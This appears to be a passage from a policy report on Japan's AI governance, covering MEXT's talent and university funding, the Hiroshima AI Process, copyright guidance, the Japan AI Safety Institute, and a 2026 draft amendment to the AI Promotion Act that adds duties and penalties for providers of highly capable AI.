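The accreditation scheme stops at the applied level, so it cannot show whether Japan trains 2,000 experts a year. MEXT supports the expert tier partly through BOOST, which JST has run for the ministry since fiscal 2023. BOOST funds doctoral students and young researchers in AI and in fields that combine AI with other subjects. MEXT also uses national universities' operating grants to pay for the consortium's work, which includes strengthening doctoral programmes in data science and computer science.

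MEXT has put 300.2 billion yen into a fund for universities and technical colleges, according to the university management magazine リクルート カレッジマネジメント (2025). This is about eight times the budget of MEXT's AI for Science research programme, although the fund also covers green technology and pays out over many years. Applications opened in fiscal 2023. Under one strand, a public or private university that converts or opens faculties in digital or green fields can receive up to about 2 billion yen over eight years in most cases. Another strand pays universities and technical colleges to train more advanced computing specialists.

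MEXT justified the fund in October 2024 on the grounds that only 35 per cent of Japanese degrees were in science and related subjects, against 39 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in South Korea. 旺文社 教育情報センター calculated in February 2026 that the universities chosen from 2023 to 2025 plan about 22,000 more places in science and computing by 2030, including places converted from other subjects. Some of these universities have abandoned their projects. The new places are mainly for undergraduates, so few of these students could become AI researchers before the 2030s. The universities will also hire from the same small pool of teachers.

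The second AI Basic Plan promises established researchers better pay and living conditions, to attract leading people from Japan and abroad. The Cabinet Office leads the measure, with support from MEXT and METI.

### From tiers to professions

Article 14 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to work with local governments, research institutes and businesses on measures to secure and train people with expert and broad knowledge for every stage from basic research to everyday use of AI. Article 15 requires it to promote education, learning and publicity so that citizens understand AI. Japanese Law Translation's text of the two articles contains no numbers or deadlines.

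Ministers could have added new targets in the Basic Plan. Instead, the Cabinet Office replaced the pyramid with five kinds of AI professional:

- **Appropriate users** have the minimum knowledge to use AI properly, which all citizens should aim for.
- **Research and development professionals** have a deep understanding of AI and carry out basic research and development.
- **Implementation professionals** fit AI to the needs of a particular workplace and must understand both.
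- **Governance professionals** write and run the rules that keep AI safe and trustworthy.
- **Innovation professionals** use AI to change how the economy and society work.

The 2019 tiers ranked people by how much they knew, whereas the plan's five profiles describe what people do. This makes sense now that AI agents can write code and carry out tasks, since a hospital may need someone who knows its routines more than it needs another graduate trained in applied statistics. But the plan gives no yearly number for any profile, so it will be harder to judge than the 2019 strategy. None of its six measures on developing and securing talent mentions innovation professionals by name.

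The Cabinet Office leads all six measures. MEXT supports five, METI supports all but the one on schools, and the health and labour ministry supports three. METI and the labour ministry, which already run examinations, training grants and public courses for retraining, work on that area with MEXT's support.

MEXT is involved in all of this work except the study of which skills the economy will need, which the Cabinet Office carries out with METI and the labour ministry. MEXT therefore relies on other ministries' forecasts of demand, as it already does when recruiting universities to the accreditation scheme. Its April briefing cited METI's estimate that by 2040 Japan will have 3.39 million too few people who can work with AI and robots and 4.37 million too many office workers.

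The measure that MEXT leads, in a separate part of the plan, covers education suited to an age of AI. It aims to strengthen judgement, critical thinking and responsibility for decisions. It also calls for schools and universities to keep some learning offline, so that dependence on AI does not stop students from acquiring abilities they need. The concern with critical thinking dates back to the 2019 strategy, which gave MEXT the task of promoting liberal arts teaching at universities, partly so that students would not accept an AI system's answers uncritically.

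## Rules, safety testing and the Hiroshima AI Process

MEXT trains many of the people who will build and use AI in Japan but writes few of the rules they will work under. MIC and METI wrote the main guidelines for firms, and MIC, the foreign ministry and the Cabinet Office lead most of the diplomacy. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is housed in an agency that METI oversees. MEXT's influence is greatest on copyright, through its Agency for Cultural Affairs.

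Most of these rules are soft law, meaning guidelines that the government expects firms to follow but cannot enforce. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment to the AI Promotion Act that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

### A voluntary code for developers

Japan held the presidency of the G7 group of large democracies in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, G7 leaders called for talks on generative AI, and the Hiroshima AI Process began the same month. In October the G7 published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct on how to apply them. Under the code, developers should look for risks before release, partly by having testers attack the system, and watch for misuse afterwards. They should also publish what the system can and cannot do, protect it from theft and help users recognise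 AI-generated content.

The G7 later extended the principles to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI, according to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The G7 also added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks such as disinformation. This principle and an earlier one on safety research are close to MEXT's ordinary work, but most of the others concern how firms behave.

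The code has no penalties, so it depends on publicity. In December 2024 the G7 finished a questionnaire based on the code. Developers complete it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers. J-AISI reports that 25 organisations had responded by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies. Japanese firms have clearly supported the scheme, but 25 is a small number worldwide. The organisations also describe their own conduct, so their answers are weak evidence that their systems are safe.

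Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support outside the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions and has since grown to more than 50.

Article 17 of the AI Promotion Act requires the national government to promote international cooperation and take an active part in writing international norms. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office names MEXT in one of seven international measures, a measure led by the foreign ministry to help AI industries develop in poorer countries. MIC leads on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, with support from the foreign ministry and METI. The Cabinet Office leads a broader measure on the Hiroshima AI Process and the international network of AI safety institutes. METI alone handles international technical standards, and MIC alone supports projects through an expert centre in Tokyo.

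### Guidelines for firms and researchers

The Hiroshima code also shaped the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and METI issued in April 2024 to replace their earlier guidelines. The last of those were METI's 2022 guidelines on AI governance, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), a slide deck by the METI official 飯野. The 2024 guidelines contain separate advice for developers, providers and business users, including advice that developers of the most advanced systems follow the Hiroshima code. They have no separate part for universities, so a university that builds a model or buys one for its staff has to work out which of these roles it has.

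The two ministries are now revising the guidelines to cover AI agents and physical AI. MIC's expert panel began this work on 30 October 2026, and a new version is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). Officials proposed that agents have as few permissions as possible and that operators be able to stop them when something goes wrong. Another working group is revising the guidelines' list of risks. It met three times between August and October, and the secretariat kept its explanatory papers private each time, according to the same site's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Outsiders can read summaries of the discussion but not the proposals being discussed.

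Article 13 of the Act requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. An expert report had recommended this in February 2025, and its official summary names the Hiroshima AI Process as the model. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. They are also voluntary, but they address research institutes directly. In its outline of the draft, the Cabinet Office asked universities, public institutes and firms to do the same five things:

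- oversee their use of AI across the whole organisation
- be open enough to earn the trust of the people affected
- make their systems sufficiently safe
- keep operations running so that the environment stays safe
- show consideration for people with a stake in the data

These requests are broad enough to suit a university laboratory or a telecoms company, so they give researchers little practical help. The point about data probably matters most in universities, where researchers often collect other people's text, images or medical records.

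The Act places a weaker duty to cooperate on universities than on businesses. In Japanese Law Translation's wording, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, while research institutes are only to "endeavor to cooperate". A university that ignored the Article 13 guidelines would therefore be in a stronger legal position than a business that did so, although neither would face a penalty.

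Under the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office leads the work of writing further guidelines, with the Digital Agency, MIC and METI. The plan doesn't name MEXT for this work, so it could take part only as one of the "relevant ministries". MEXT does write guidance for its own field, including the guidelines on generative AI in schools.

### Copyright

MEXT has a much stronger position on copyright because its Agency for Cultural Affairs administers the Copyright Act. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Act has let people copy works for data analysis, including AI training, without the copyright owners' permission. The purpose must not be to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express, and the copying must not unreasonably harm the owners' interests.

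It was unclear how these conditions applied to generative AI. In March 2024 a legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council, which advises the agency, set out its interpretation in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Under this interpretation, a developer that trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works cannot rely on the exception, because one purpose of the copying is then enjoyment. A developer that bypasses technical barriers in order to copy a database sold for analysis may also lose the exception. Imitating a style is different, since copyright does not protect styles or ideas.

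The subcommittee applied the ordinary test of infringement to a model's output, which is whether the output resembles an existing work and derives from it. If the work was in the training data, the subcommittee would normally presume that the output derives from it, even if the user had never seen the work. It also concluded that a person can hold copyright in AI-generated material only by making a creative contribution to it.

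The guidance interprets existing law and does not bind the courts. It still matters well beyond MEXT's usual remit, because commercial developers need to know what they can train models on as much as universities do. It also affects research that MEXT funds, such as the NII's large language model.

Even on copyright, MEXT is not the only body involved in AI policy. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property headquarters published an interim summary on AI in 2024, and the governance part of the second Basic Plan does not name the Agency for Cultural Affairs. The plan's measure on guidelines includes legal analysis of how AI infringes people's rights, which should cover copyright. The AI Promotion Act gives copyright infringement as an example of the harm that improper use of AI can cause. The agency is the obvious body to do the copyright part of the analysis, but the Cabinet Office would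 coordinate it.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government founded J-AISI in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the METI agency that also publishes the risk working group's summaries. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, was deputy chair of the expert group that did the preparatory work for the AI Promotion Act, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). J-AISI therefore influenced the law from early on.

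Ten ministries and agencies, including MEXT, took part in J-AISI at the start. An agency under METI employs the staff, but J-AISI also works with AIST, NICT, RIKEN and the NII.

J-AISI's early work was mostly guidance. In November 2024 it presented two guides at a symposium on AI quality. One sets out what to evaluate, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Firms can use both guides to check their own products, but J-AISI could publish them without testing the most advanced models itself.

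In an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for J-AISI to become a body that developers worldwide would ask to evaluate their most capable ("frontier") models before release. Other public agencies and private organisations would help until J-AISI could do this alone. The party used Britain's AI Security Institute as its benchmark. At three meetings in February and March 2026, a government working group discussed how to strengthen J-AISI, according to a Cabinet Office record from April.

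Ministers took up much of this in July. Under the second Basic Plan, J-AISI is to evaluate frontier AI with national security in mind, collect information on how well models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them, and share information in a crisis. The government also promises to recruit more technical specialists and to use J-AISI's results in guidelines and ministries' work. It sets no staffing target, so it will be hard to tell whether it has kept its promise to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute.

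The table lists the ministries that the Cabinet Office names in the plan for the main tasks on rules and testing.

| Task | Lead | Others named | MEXT's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 inquiries and review of the Act | Cabinet Office | None | Only as a "relevant ministry" |
| Further guidelines | Cabinet Office | Digital Agency, MIC, METI | Only as a "relevant ministry" |
| Strengthening J-AISI | Cabinet Office | MIC, METI | Only as a "relevant ministry" |
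| Platforms for evaluating AI | Cabinet Office | MIC, MEXT, METI | Supporting |
| Recognising AI-generated content | MIC | MEXT, METI | Supporting |
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | MIC | Foreign ministry, METI | None |

MEXT has a named role where the government needs new testing technology. This division of work makes some sense, because RIKEN and the NII can develop methods for measuring whether a model is reliable, while J-AISI needs people who can run those tests quickly on new commercial models. But MEXT has no named role in deciding which models J-AISI should test or what the government should do about a bad result.

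### Why Article 16 was not enough

The government's main tool for dealing with harmful AI is still Article 16 of the Act, which covers inquiries and advice. The state can advise research institutes as well as firms, but it cannot order anyone to answer questions or change a product.

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a seven-member working group to review the law. The chair, Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, and two other members are professors at national universities, which MEXT funds. The professors sit as individuals and do not represent the ministry. The other members are two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

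At the first meeting, on 28 October, members found several gaps in Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞. Voluntary requests for information worked only in some cases. The article concerns infringements that have already happened, so it is a poor basis for demanding a report when serious harm is only likely. The development and testing of AI are also largely unregulated, because Japan's industry-specific laws mostly govern how people use it.

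The working group's outline of 18 November gave a more specific reason for change. Some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, 日本時事新聞 reports. Officials did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the refusals were. But they do show that the duty to cooperate has little force without a penalty.

### The draft amendment

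On 11 November, officials classified AI by capability and risks by type, and proposed new legal duties only where highly capable AI poses certain grave risks. These include cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

Under the outline of 18 November, the law would work as follows:

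1. Providers of highly capable AI services would have to take measures to keep them safe.
2. They would have to report serious harm, and the state could demand further information.
3. If a provider's safety measures were inadequate, the state could recommend changes and then order them.
4. Providers that broke reporting duties or defied orders would face penalties.
5. J-AISI would have a larger role.

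A company would face a penalty only if it refused to report or ignored the state's instructions, not for poor safety measures alone. Officials called this an "indirect" penalty and said that regulating AI development or use itself would not be appropriate. The arrangement addresses the complaint about firms that would not cooperate, but it is less suited to preventing a sudden disaster. If a provider's poor safeguards allowed a serious attack, the state could demand answers and improvements afterwards, but it could not directly penalise the original failure under this law.

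Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Officials did not want to automatically give the same duties to companies that merely build another firm's model into their own products.

The government outlined the bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that officials seem to have companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo report carried by Sina confirms the duties to ensure safety and report serious incidents. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists fines of up to 100 million yen for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals, and also mentions on-site inspections. The Jiji report doesn't include these figures, which could change before the bill reaches the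 Diet.

### What the companies want

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models. The submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI are not public. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the others.

Anthropic was the most favourable to regulation. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported government oversight, with clear rules only for frontier developers. It accepted binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit regular risk reports, and suggested that the risk reports be made every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. That would give the voluntary scheme a legal use, but officials would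 need to check whether its questionnaire covers what the new law requires.

Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed imposing duties on firms before they release a model. It wanted incident reports limited to events such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would reduce paperwork but leave out near misses, from which a safety institute could learn a great deal. Google also argued that safety standards should apply to every business, whatever its size or home country, and to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

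SB Intuitions worried about trade secrets and foreign competition. It argued that domestic firms would bear the costs if Japan could not enforce its rules on foreign providers.

The outline addresses many of these concerns. Officials promised to align the rules with those of other countries, protect confidential information and avoid duplicate reports. They agreed with SB Intuitions on foreign services, and their focus on highly capable AI is closer to Anthropic's position than to Google's call for universal standards.

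The hardest question is how to define "highly capable". The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, while California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ for frontier models. Members of the working group pointed out that developers will need less computing over time to reach the same ability, so the law should also use tests of what a model can do. J-AISI's evaluations would then matter much more, because a test result could determine whether a company has any legal duties.

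Officials also have to decide how to enforce orders abroad, how to handle open-weight models whose developers are unknown, and how far to expand J-AISI. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish its full reform proposals by the end of the year. The government wants to submit the bill to the Diet early but has not announced a date.

### Where this leaves universities

According to 日本時事新聞, the outline of 18 November assigns no task to MEXT. It gives the new powers to "the state" and singles out only J-AISI for a larger role. The Cabinet Office is running the review.

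The new duties would apply to providers of AI services, so they probably would not cover a university laboratory that trained a model purely for research. They might cover an institute that offered a powerful model to the public, even free of charge. The working group had discussed whether to regulate research and development as well as services, and the outline's definition of a provider does not depend on whether an organisation is a company. The capability threshold may exclude most academic models, but officials have not yet set it.

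If the government keeps the present Article 16 alongside the new powers, it could still advise universities about harmful research. It could not penalize universities that ignored the advice, unless they also ran a service that the amendment covered.
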